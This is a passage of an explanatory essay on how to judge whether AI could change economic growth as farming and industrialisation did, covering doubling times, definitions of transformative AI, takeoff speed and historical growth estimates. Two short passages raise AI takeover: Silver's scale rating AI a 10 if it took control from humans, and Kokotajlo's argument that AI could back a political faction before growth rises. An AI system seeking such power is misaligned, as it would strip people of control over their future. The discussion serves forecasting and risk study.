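# Judging Whether a Technology Will Change Economic Growth as Farming and Industry Did, and How Fast

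## What is being judged, and the growth arithmetic it needs

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces, after adjusting for inflation. Economists call the world's total output gross world product (GWP). Historians of the long run usually credit two changes with permanently raising the growth rate of GWP: the spread of farming, which began about ten thousand years ago, and industrialisation, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. A growth transition is a lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy.

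Most inventions, including some very good ones, do not change economic growth as farming and industry did. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, the economist Basil Halperin (2026) puts the growth of output per person in the United States at a steady 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Electricity, cars, computers and the web all spread in that period, and none of them visibly changed the growth rate.

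Anyone who claims that a new technology will change economic growth as farming and industry did is proposing a third case where there have been only two. People now make this claim mostly about artificial intelligence. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy built the comparison into its term "transformative AI", but found that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller, about the scale of what people call a "fourth industrial revolution". The problem is how to judge such a claim before growth figures show whether it is true.

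### How large, how likely, how fast

The claim combines three questions: how large the change would be (whether world growth would go from 3 percent a year to 4, or to 30), how likely it is, and how many years it would take once the technology begins to matter. Evidence on one question is often not evidence on the others.

ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, which *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) calls the most rapid product launch in history. The launch shows how quickly people can take up software, but a product could reach everyone in two months and add only half a percent to output. Industrialisation had a large effect on growth, but it took a long time. On Halperin's figures, growth per person took more than a century to climb from about 0.1 percent a year around 1750 to 1 percent around 1870.

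People also confuse how likely a growth transition is with how fast it would be. Suppose a forecaster thinks a transition has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, an even chance of taking less than five years. The forecaster's overall probability of a transition that fast is 5 percent, but a listener who catches only "less than five years" will think it is much higher.

AI forecasters call the speed of the change "takeoff speed", after the way an aircraft runs along the ground before it climbs. W. W. Rostow had used "take-off" in 1960 for the stage at which a country's industrial growth becomes self-sustaining. Writers on AI disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines it as the period from some threshold, often human-level ability, to an AI able to control the fate of civilisation.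 In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) starts earlier, when AI first has a massive economic impact, because he thinks there is more disagreement about the period before human-level AI. The full version of that work, the *Takeoff speeds report*, counts a month as fast and 50 years as slow.

Davidson also separates the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. AI might go from modest to superhuman in a year while regulation or a shortage of physical equipment held back its economic effects for decades. The comparison with farming and industry is about impact, so the impact takeoff is the relevant one.

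Takeoff speed is also different from the date takeoff begins. A three-year takeoff could begin in 2030 or in 2090; forecasters call the question of when "AI timelines". The word "slow" can mislead because a slower takeoff can bring human-level AI sooner. If AI improves gradually, the earlier systems are already useful enough to speed up the development of later ones. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* therefore recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Some people expect no takeoff, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* defines as the view that growth will never reach a very high rate, perhaps 30 percent a year, even after the development of AI. That view concerns the size of the change rather than its speed.

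### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's increase is a percentage of a total that includes earlier increases. An economy growing at rate g per year is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting this multiple equal to 2 gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is about 0.69/g for small g. Robert Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, therefore divides 69 by the percentage rate. Many people use 70, which is easier to divide mentally.

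| Growth per year | Doubling time, by the rule of 70 | Doubling time, exact | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 700 years | 693 years | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| 1% | 70 years | 70 years | 1.16 times | 1.35 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 23 years | 1.56 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

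The world economy is now growing at about the rate in the 3 percent row. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects growth of 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. At the rate in the top row, the economy grows by 7 percent over a seventy-year life, which is too slow for anyone to notice. The bottom row, 30 percent, is the threshold for what forecasters call explosive growth. That rate is ten times 3 percent, but after 30 years it makes the economy more than a thousand times as large as 3 percent growth would have.

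Lucas applied the rule to incomes per person between 1960 and 1980. India's grew at 1.4 percent a year and South Korea's at 7 percent. At those rates, Indian incomes would double every 50 years and Korean incomes every 10. Over the 50 years that separate a grandchild from a grandparent, Indian incomes would double once and Korean incomes five times, making the Indian grandchild twice as well off as the grandparent and the Korean grandchild 32 times as well off.

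When an economy grows at a constant rate, each doubling takes as long as the one before. A growth transition therefore appears in the record as a doubling time that falls and stays lower.

### Total output and output per person

Total output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. To a good approximation the two rates add:

growth of total output ≈ growth of population + growth of output per person.

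The same calculation works with hours of labour in place of people. In the figures Lucas used, American output grew 2.9 percent a year between 1909 and 1957 and hours worked grew 1.3 percent a year, so output per hour grew about 1.6 percent a year.

Total output and output per person can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. In Halperin's account, any rise in wages before industrialisation allowed more children to survive, and population grew until wages were back at subsistence. Under those conditions, a better way of getting food increases the population but barely raises income per person, so someone who looks only at output per person could conclude that farming had no effect on growth. Farming and industry can both count as changes in growth when the measure is total output, although output per person is the measure that tracks living standards.

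Growth in total output is easily confused with growth in output per person. Halperin gives the modern doubling time of world output as about 35 years, which implies 2 percent growth, but that is the American rate per person. At the IMF's 3.0 percent for total world output, the doubling time is 23 years. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 23 years for 2000 and 19 for 2019.

### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

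Suppose a technology makes the whole economy 20 percent more productive, and the gain takes ten years to spread. If the economy would otherwise have grown at 3 percent a year, it grows at about 4.9 percent for those ten years and then drops back to 3. After that, it remains 20 percent larger than it would have been but grows no faster. Economists call this a level effect.

Suppose that growth rises from 3 to 4 percent and stays there, which is a growth effect. After ten years the economy is 10 percent ahead of its old path. Its lead exceeds the one-off gain in the nineteenth year and reaches 34 percent after thirty years. After a century the economy is more than two and a half times as large as it would have been. For the first decade, the one-off gain looks like the bigger change, and a decade of fast growth is not enough by itself to tell which one has happened.

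Lucas thought the distinction was fundamental and complained that even sophisticated discussions muddled it. He pointed out that removing an inefficiency that reduces output by 5 percent would be an enormous achievement, but spread over ten years it would add only half a percentage point to annual growth, and nothing after that. He wrote that the growth rate of an entire economy is "not an easy thing to move ...". In his favourite example, from a list the economist Edward Denison drew up in 1961, eliminating all crime and rehabilitating every criminal would add at most 0.03 of a percentage point to American growth.

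This follows from the model Lucas was using, in which output per person grows in the long run at the rate of technical progress divided by labour's share of income. For the United States of 1909–57, that is 1.05 percent divided by 0.75, or 1.4 percent. Saving does not appear in the formula, so a thriftier country ends up richer without growing faster. Only a change in the pace of technical progress would make much difference. Because the model takes that pace as given, it is useful for showing how little most things affect long-run growth, but not for judging whether some invention could speed up invention.

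Forecasts about AI differ on this point. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give an example in which generative AI makes people who work with information 30 percent more productive. Such work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so total output rises by 18 percent (30 percent of 60 percent). If that gain arrives over ten years on top of ordinary productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, output after twenty years is about 1.6 times its starting value, compared with 1.35 times without AI. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, output reaches about 1.9 times its starting value. That second assumption accounts for most of the long-run difference.

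*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects an almost pure level effect. AI makes American output 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075, but permanently adds less than 0.04 of a percentage point to annual growth. At that rate, doubling the economy relative to its old path would take about 1,750 years. The method could hardly produce any other result, because it multiplies the share of the economy that AI can affect by the expected cost savings and, as Arnon acknowledges, leaves out AI's possible effect on innovation.

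*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses three examples to distinguish inventions by their effect on growth. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread through workplaces, and then the boost to growth ended. The electric dynamo was a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy adopts, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. For instance, factories that no longer had to drive every machine by belts from a central engine could rearrange their floors, which brought further gains. Each such gain raises growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did, but the gains overlap, so the boost lasts longer. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, and a sustained rise in growth looks most plausible from inventions of this kind.

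They judge that generative AI has the marks of both the dynamo and the microscope. That is encouraging but falls well short of a growth transition. They reproduce a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, including writing, iron, printing and the motor vehicle. If each had lastingly raised the growth rate, people would count more than two great transitions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) likewise treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a higher level of change than electricity brought. However, the steady American trend does not prove that electricity or computers contributed nothing to growth, because growth might have slowed without them.

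### Reference classes and base rates

A builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could study the plans to judge whether six weeks is realistic, or call the builder's last ten clients and learn that eight of the ten kitchens ran late. Those ten jobs are a reference class, the set of past cases to compare the new one with. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 80 percent.

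Now suppose that four of the ten clients left the plumbing where it was, as this customer intends to, and that only two of those four jobs ran late. The base rate drops to 50 percent. The smaller class resembles the new job more closely, but four kitchens is a small sample. There is no formula for choosing between the classes. Whichever figure the customer starts with, they can adjust it up or down as they learn more about the job, such as that the cabinets are already in the warehouse.

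The difficulty is far worse with growth transitions, because there have been only two. Two is a sizeable share of sixteen general-purpose technologies but a negligible share of all inventions ever made. Halperin finds the same problem in the growth record. A forecaster can anchor on the last 150 years of steady growth, or on the whole of human history, over which the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to a few decades. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the steady 150 years and still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence would accelerate growth, though he expects the steps that remain slow to hold the acceleration back.

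A forecaster first decides what would count as comparable to farming or industry, before looking at the candidate technology. The next steps are to measure what those two did to growth, choose a model of long-run growth to interpret the measurements, and pick a reference class and compute a base rate. The forecaster then compares the technology with steam, railways, electricity and computers, and asks which limit on growth it would remove. The forecaster also counts how often earlier announced revolutions arrived, and discounts claims from people who gain by exaggerating. The last steps are to estimate how fast the transition would be and check the verdict against current economic data.

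## Deciding what counts as comparable to farming or industry

Almost any widely used invention resembles the industrial revolution in some respect, so forecasters need to choose a criterion before they assess a technology. Writers have proposed direct comparison with farming and industry, levels of social change, growth thresholds and a scale of importance. These criteria lead to different answers even for familiar inventions such as the printing press.

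### Direct comparison

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can satisfy in any of three ways:

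- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

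Forecasters can measure only the condition about jobs and wages, because the other two depend on knowing what a comparable transition is. But that condition concerns what AI could do, so AI could meet it even if laws kept people in their jobs and growth stayed at 3 percent. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would very likely meet the simple one too, but acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other.

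Karnofsky's condition fixes the list of tasks at 2016, and the choice of date matters. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a similar test, that AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, object that people's tasks change as machines take over the old ones. Machines probably already do more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, so with the list fixed at that year, the economy passed Khosla's test long ago. If the list is updated every year, the economy might never pass, however much machines take over.

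Many readers took Karnofsky to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a term that implies a second and a third have already happened. Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the changes after the second and third. A fourth in that series could therefore be large and still fall far short of what Karnofsky meant.

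Some later definitions add a condition about speed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines transformative AI as an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but vastly faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute a similar condition to Karnofsky, whose 2016 definitions say nothing about speed. Under the Stanford wording, AI that raised growth tenfold over 150 years would not be transformative, even though industrialisation did about the same. A definition that includes speed also can't be used to ask how fast a transformation would be, because it excludes every slow one.

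### Levels of change

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone divide transformative change into levels by how many parts of life it reaches and how extreme it is. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that even a group with the will, knowledge and resources to try could not undo it.

A narrowly transformative technology irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. A transformative technology changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of this change is a rise in productivity across the economy. A radically transformative technology also causes radical changes in the measures people use for human progress and well-being. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the agricultural and industrial revolutions at this last level.

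This classification separates how permanent a change is from how large it is. Society could not give up electricity without catastrophic loss of life, but that dependence does not show that electricity changed long-run growth. The classification's weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "radical", so two people could agree on all the facts about a technology and still put it at different levels.

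Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced radical change on its own. Historians do not agree that the steam engine alone explains the industrial revolution, which seems to have needed a cluster of technologies and favourable social conditions. If so, asking whether one invention is "another industrial revolution" holds it to a standard that no invention has met. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might be an exception because it is a method that produces many technologies, from language processing to robotics.

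### Growth thresholds

A numerical threshold leaves little room for judgement. Tom Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. This is useful for asking whether growth could become explosive, but it cannot define "comparable to farming or industry", because world output has never grown that fast, even after the spread of farming and industry.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, defines software as transformative if it would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable. With growth at 3 percent, this threshold also comes to 30 percent, but because it is relative, it can be applied to the past. Industrialisation roughly meets it, since on Halperin's figures growth per person rose from 0.1 to 1 percent a year.

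Farming also seems to meet the standard of a tenfold acceleration. If world output took 100,000 years to double before farming, a tenfold acceleration would mean doubling every 10,000 years. By rough estimates, the world's population grew from 4 million to 14 million between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, which is nearly two doublings in 7,000 years. Output must have grown about as fast as population, since it had to keep those people alive.

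Other economists use a much lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have since proposed three to five times the historical growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. In Lucas's formula, with his American figures, that would raise growth of output per person from 1.4 percent a year to between 4.2 and 7 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's effects as transformative in a scenario where GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030.

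With thresholds this far apart, two forecasters who both give transformative AI a 20 percent chance may be predicting very different things.

### Welfare as well as output

Anyone who uses a growth threshold assumes that output is the right thing to measure. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser compared output with other measures by charting six series from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy captured per person, war-making capacity (as a stand-in for technology in general) and the share of people living in democracies.

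All six series improve sharply shortly after 1800. GDP per person had stayed between about 90 and 200 dollars, at 1990 prices, since ancient times. It reached 300 dollars in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Average life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years over the whole pre-industrial era, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Nothing else in recorded history changed the series nearly as much. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's population, but it did not lastingly change the trend in any of them.

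The agreement between the six is weaker evidence than it looks, because parts of the flat stretch before 1800 are assumptions. Muehlhauser drew early life expectancy and poverty as slowly changing lines to match what historians generally believe. The democracy data start in 1800, and Muehlhauser set earlier years to zero. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. There were no usable long-run data for happiness, social ties or slavery. Still, the rise after 1800 is so large that better early data would probably not change the main result.

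Output alone gives the same answer as the wider set of measures for the industrial revolution, but probably not for farming. Farming began before written records, so Muehlhauser says little about it, but the blog Cold Takes offers the guess that quality of life fell noticeably when people took it up. Total output still rose because many more people were alive. Counting only improvements in welfare would therefore leave one precedent instead of two, which makes a large difference to any base rate.

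### Silver's scale of importance

The forecaster Nate Silver ranks inventions from 1 to 10 on his Technological Richter Scale, named after the scale for earthquakes. thezvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* reproduces it from Silver's book *On the Edge*. A 7 is one of the leading inventions of its decade, such as credit cards. An 8 is a candidate for invention of the century, such as cars, electricity or the internet. The 9s include fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and nuclear weapons. A 10 begins a new epoch for the planet, as AI would if it took control from humans. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* puts both agriculture and the industrial revolution below 10. The only 10 it names so far is the emergence of humans as the dominant species.

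On the earthquake scale, as Silver describes it, each step up is ten times as powerful and about a tenth as common. Silver's scale for inventions borrows both features, but seismologists have instruments to measure earthquakes, and no instrument measures inventions. His scale can rank a 9 above an 8, but nobody has measured the 9 as ten times larger, so the scale is ordinal.

Even the ranking is open to dispute. Silver placed the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. When thezvi polled readers on the blockchain against several of the 6s, they heavily favored the 6s.

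The larger problem for judging growth is that the scale measures every kind of importance. Silver puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. That is a good reason to call them important, but it has no bearing on how fast the economy grew after 1945.

### The case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, argues that world GDP is a poor guide to both AI timelines and takeoff speed. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thinks it could easily come before growth picks up. Speeding up the whole economy takes years because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political or military power might take less time. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace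 ordinary workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. People outside Europe who waited for world output to accelerate before worrying would have been far too late.

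One reply is that growth in the leading countries gave an earlier signal. By rough estimates, Britain's population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent over the next two centuries, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example gave weaker support than it had first seemed to, but still thought a decisive change could come before any such signal.

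The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), calls GDP growth at best a lagging indicator. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise work by Coyle and a co-author, listing free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services among the gains that GDP misses.

The main argument for using output is that historians can estimate it, however roughly, across thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable series for how much control people had over their future. A comparison with farming needs a quantity that can be estimated for both periods, and total output (with population standing in for it in the earliest periods) is one of the few available. Kokotajlo's argument is a strong reason not to wait for GDP to change before preparing for AI, but a much weaker reason to drop output when judging whether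 a technology changed growth.

### Three inventions and two precedents

The table applies the criteria to the printing press, electricity and the internet. It also includes farming and industry as a check on the criteria, since both should meet them.

| Criterion | Farming | Industry | Printing press | Electricity | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition comparable to farming or industry | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
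| As significant as industry, and much faster | No | No | No | No | No |
| Level of change | Radical | Radical | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| World growth above 30% a year | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tenfold rise in world growth | Probably | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Sharp lasting rise in welfare measures | Probably not | Yes | No | No separate rise | Too recent |
| Silver's scale | 9 | Below 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

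Verdicts on the printing press vary the most. On Silver's scale it ranks with agriculture and above electricity. Yet three and a half centuries after Gutenberg, GDP per person was still within the range seen in ancient times. Someone could argue that cheap books helped bring about the industrial revolution, which would fit Karnofsky's loose phrase about bringing about a transition. His detailed definition is stricter and requires the technology to be the most significant driver. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not classify the press. It goes at the middle level here because it appears on the list of general-purpose technologies and its effects were broad and hard to reverse.

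Electricity is the hardest case to judge by a welfare criterion. Life expectancy more than doubled during the century in which electricity spread, but much else spread in that century too, and the sharp turn in Muehlhauser's series had come earlier. Electricity is easier to judge by growth. It doesn't qualify, because American output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. The internet doesn't qualify by growth either, though Muehlhauser's series stop in 2000, before most people had gone online.

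The tenfold rise is the only numerical criterion that includes both precedents and excludes all three inventions. A technology that tripled world growth to 9 percent, so that the economy doubled every eight years, would still fail this demanding test.

### Two common errors

People often change the threshold after seeing the evidence. Suppose AI raised world growth to 6 percent a year and kept it there. Someone who had predicted a new industrial revolution could point out that the change was broad and irreversible, and that growth had doubled. Someone who had denied it could reply that growth was far below 30 percent. Both would be right by criteria they chose afterwards. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down, before they look at the evidence, the measure, the threshold and how long growth must stay above it. Giving separate probabilities for several thresholds, such as 6, 10 and 30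 percent, also makes the forecast depend less on any one of them.

The other error is to assume that an important technology will change the growth rate. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy. That would be a great medical achievement, but the gain is less than a tenth of the worldwide increase in life expectancy since industrialisation, and the cure would probably do little for growth. The same error affects claims about AI. Second Thoughts quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as calling AI "more profound than electricity or fire". Electricity did not visibly raise the long-run growth rate, so AI could be more profound than electricity and still leave growth at 3 percent.

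## Measuring what farming and industrialisation did to growth

Nobody recorded output when farming began, so historians infer its effect on growth from population estimates. They have far better evidence for industrialisation, with English accounts, wages and prices going back to the thirteenth century. They still disagree about when growth began to rise and how quickly it rose.

### Population as a stand-in for output

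Population can stand in for output as long as living standards stay near subsistence. Living standards do vary, but the resulting error is easy to bound. World output per person before industrialisation seems to have stayed between about 450 and 700 dollars a year at 1990 prices. (Muehlhauser's series is much lower, but its highest value is also only a little more than twice its lowest.) If incomes had climbed from the bottom of that range to the top between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, the 56 percent rise would have added only 0.006 of a percentage point to annual growth. Population grew by about 0.018 percent a year over that period, from roughly 4 million to 14 million, so total output would have grown by about 0.024 percent a year.

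If the same rise in incomes had taken 500 years, it would have added 0.09 percentage points to annual output growth, several times the rate of population growth. Population growth therefore approximates output growth reasonably well over millennia but poorly over a few centuries.

There is some evidence that living standards before farming were about the same as those just before industrialisation. If so, population can also be used as a proxy for output across the move to farming.

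### Where the world population figures come from

The figures of 4 million and 14 million come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer joined the atlas's figures to older estimates from the ecologist Edward Deevey, and much of the later work on long-run growth uses the combined series. Deevey's estimates for the Stone Age, published in 1960, were little more than assumed densities multiplied by the area people occupied.

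Deevey's and the atlas's population estimates for early farming differ greatly. For 4000 BCE, Deevey estimated 86.5 million people, while the atlas gives 7 million. Deevey's figures imply growth of about 0.07 percent a year over the previous four thousand years, and the atlas's imply about 0.01 percent a year between 10,000 and 4000 BCE.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that most premodern growth data are extremely unreliable.

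Series for world output are no more reliable than the population figures. In 1998 the economist J. Bradford DeLong published one that goes back a million years. For the earliest periods, he used population estimates like these and inferred income per person largely from how fast population was growing. His series is therefore not independent evidence for the population figures.

The usual estimates have population growing from 4 million to 14 million over the first 7,000 years of farming. If each estimate is off by a factor of two, population could have shrunk slightly, from 8 million to 7 million, or grown from 2 million to 28 million, which is 0.038 percent a year, twice the usual figure.

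Estimates for later periods are not much more reliable. The atlas puts the population at 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Its figures imply growth of 0.08 percent a year over the three millennia before 1 CE and 0.06 percent a year from then until 1500. A critic who disputes most of Garfinkel's conclusions agrees with him that the estimate for 1 CE could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 1.5. If the true population was 1.5 times the estimate, growth fell from 0.10 to 0.03 percent a year after 1 CE. If it was two-thirds of the estimate, growth rose from 0.07 to 0.09 percent. The figures therefore can't settle whether growth was speeding up or slowing down in the fifteen centuries before 1500.

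World population cannot have grown at anything like 0.05 percent a year for most of the time before farming, because there would have been no room for so many people. This conclusion holds despite the uncertainties above, since it depends more on arithmetic than on data. Even if only 1,000 people were alive 200,000 years ago and 10 million when farming began, an extreme assumption in favour of fast growth among foragers, their numbers would have grown by an average of only 0.005 percent a year. Halperin's doubling time of 100,000 years implies 0.0007 percent.

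### Radiocarbon dates and cemeteries

Archaeologists can estimate population growth in a single region without knowing the world total. More people leave more charcoal, bone and grain, so researchers collect all the radiocarbon dates from a region and add up their probability distributions. They read a rising curve as a growing population and use its slope to estimate the growth rate.

Farming reached Scandinavia about 6,000 years ago, and curves of this kind rise in several regions there at about that time. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion in the spread of the Neolithic in Scandinavia* uses dates from farming sites alone to estimate how fast the first farmers multiplied. Earlier studies used growth rates from pre-industrial farmers who settled empty land elsewhere, but those rates may not apply to Scandinavia because fertility tends to be lower at high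 latitudes.

Farmers' growth rate can overstate the growth of the whole population, because some of their gains came at the expense of the foragers already living there. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* fits a model of both groups to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Japan and Iberia. In all three places, the best fit starts with roughly one farmer for every seven foragers, and the foragers' decline becomes noticeable at about that ratio. To estimate the effect on total output, a forecaster has to subtract the foragers who disappeared.

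The best-known result from radiocarbon dates is evidence against the idea that farming changed the rate of population growth. H. Jabran Zahid and colleagues (2016) estimated that forager populations in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew about 0.04 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. European societies that were taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that climate or human biology set the long-run rate, and that how people got their food made little difference.

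Forager populations cannot have grown by 0.04 percent a year for long, because that rate multiplies a population by 16 in 7,000 years and by more than 160,000 in 30,000 years. The American foragers were filling a continent that people had only recently reached, as the ice age ended. Their growth is a good reason to give the warmer climate some of the credit that usually goes to farming, but it is weak evidence that world growth was already at 0.04 percent before farming. If it had been, farming would be a weaker precedent for a technology that changes growth.

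Growth rates estimated from radiocarbon dates can also hide large short-term swings in population. Archaeologists' rates for foragers are orders of magnitude lower than those anthropologists have observed in living groups. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, argue that this is because anthropologists measure short-term growth and archaeologists measure the long-run average. Suppose a band grows by 1 percent a year for 70 years, doubling in size, and then loses half its members in a famine. An anthropologist who visits before the famine records 1 percent. The radiocarbon record is too coarse to show either the boom or the crash, so an archaeologist finds a rate near zero. Two populations with the same long-run average could therefore have had very different histories.

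Comparing growth before and after farming is also difficult because people were changing how they lived and what they made, and the critic of Garfinkel distrusts radiocarbon dates as a guide to growth across such changes. Farmers who store grain and build permanent houses may leave more datable material per head than foragers do, so a curve based on those dates could rise even if population did not.

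Other methods disagree too much to serve as a check. Archaeologists have also estimated population growth around the arrival of rice farming in Kyushu, in southern Japan, by counting remains, most of which have no absolute dates. Their results vary widely because they depend on which sites researchers assume were occupied at the same time and where they place the boundaries between archaeological periods. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* uses radiocarbon dates from 1451 BCE to 100 CE partly to avoid those choices.

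The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used skeletons to study how farming changed population growth. He compared the share of children and teenagers in cemeteries from before and after farming reached each region. A population with a high birth rate has more young people, so they make up more of its dead. The share rose abruptly when farming arrived. He estimated that women were having about two more children each, and named the change the Neolithic demographic transition. Deaths later rose too, as people crowded into villages, and population growth slowed again.

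### From local booms to a world growth rate

The abrupt booms described by Bocquet-Appel and the very low growth rates reported by Zahid and colleagues can both be right. Suppose that farming lets a region support ten times as many people, and that its population grows by 1 percent a year until it reaches the new limit. Growth stops after about 230 years, so farming has had a level effect on the region. If all the world's regions go through the same change, one after another, over 5,000 years, world population grows tenfold, or by an average of 0.046 percent a year, although hardly any region is growing in a typical century.

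By any account, the transition to farming took millennia. If farming began ten thousand years ago, it took about four millennia to reach Scandinavia and about seven to reach Kyushu. People in China and the Americas also began farming independently, at different times.

On this account, farming is a less clear precedent than if it had raised the growth rate in a single jump. Part of the faster growth came from the slow spread of a one-off gain, and that part would have ended when farming ran out of new land. World population kept growing after that because farmers kept improving their crops, tools and irrigation. These data can't show how much of the growth came from each.

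### Estimating English output back to the Middle Ages

The economic historian Angus Maddison's dataset was for a long time the standard source on growth before 1870. According to Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, it contained a large amount of "guesstimation" for those years and covered only a few benchmark dates before the nineteenth century.

Economic historians have since estimated England's output sector by sector. They estimate harvests from the accounts of medieval manors and from lists of the goods that farmers left when they died. For industry they use series such as tin production and cloth exports, and for services they rely partly on the growth of towns. They then divide total output by population, which they estimate from the Domesday survey of 1086, medieval tax lists and, from the sixteenth century, parish registers. The estimates for services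 and early population are the weakest, but the result is a yearly series based on documents from the time.

Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per person grew 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. At those rates, it slightly more than doubled in the six centuries before 1700 and did so again in the next 170 years. Broadberry describes the later rate as still not particularly fast.

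Economic historians can instead estimate productivity growth from prices, by taking a weighted average of the changes in wages, rents and returns on capital after inflation. This works because everything an economy produces becomes somebody's wages, rent or return on capital. If all three rise by 10 percent after inflation and the amounts of labour, land and capital are unchanged, the same inputs must be producing 10 percent more.

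The method needs care when population changes sharply. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's workforce in 1348 and 1349, the survivors could demand higher wages because labour had become scarce. Estimating productivity from those wages alone would therefore show a large improvement in the fourteenth century that did not happen.

### The downward revision of early industrial growth

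Until the 1980s most economic historians believed that British growth had jumped in the late eighteenth century. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated in 1962 that output per person grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 1780 and 1801. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then recalculated growth and found it was much slower. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports that Crafts put growth in output per person at 0.31 percent a year for 1700–60 and 0.35 percent for 1780–1801.

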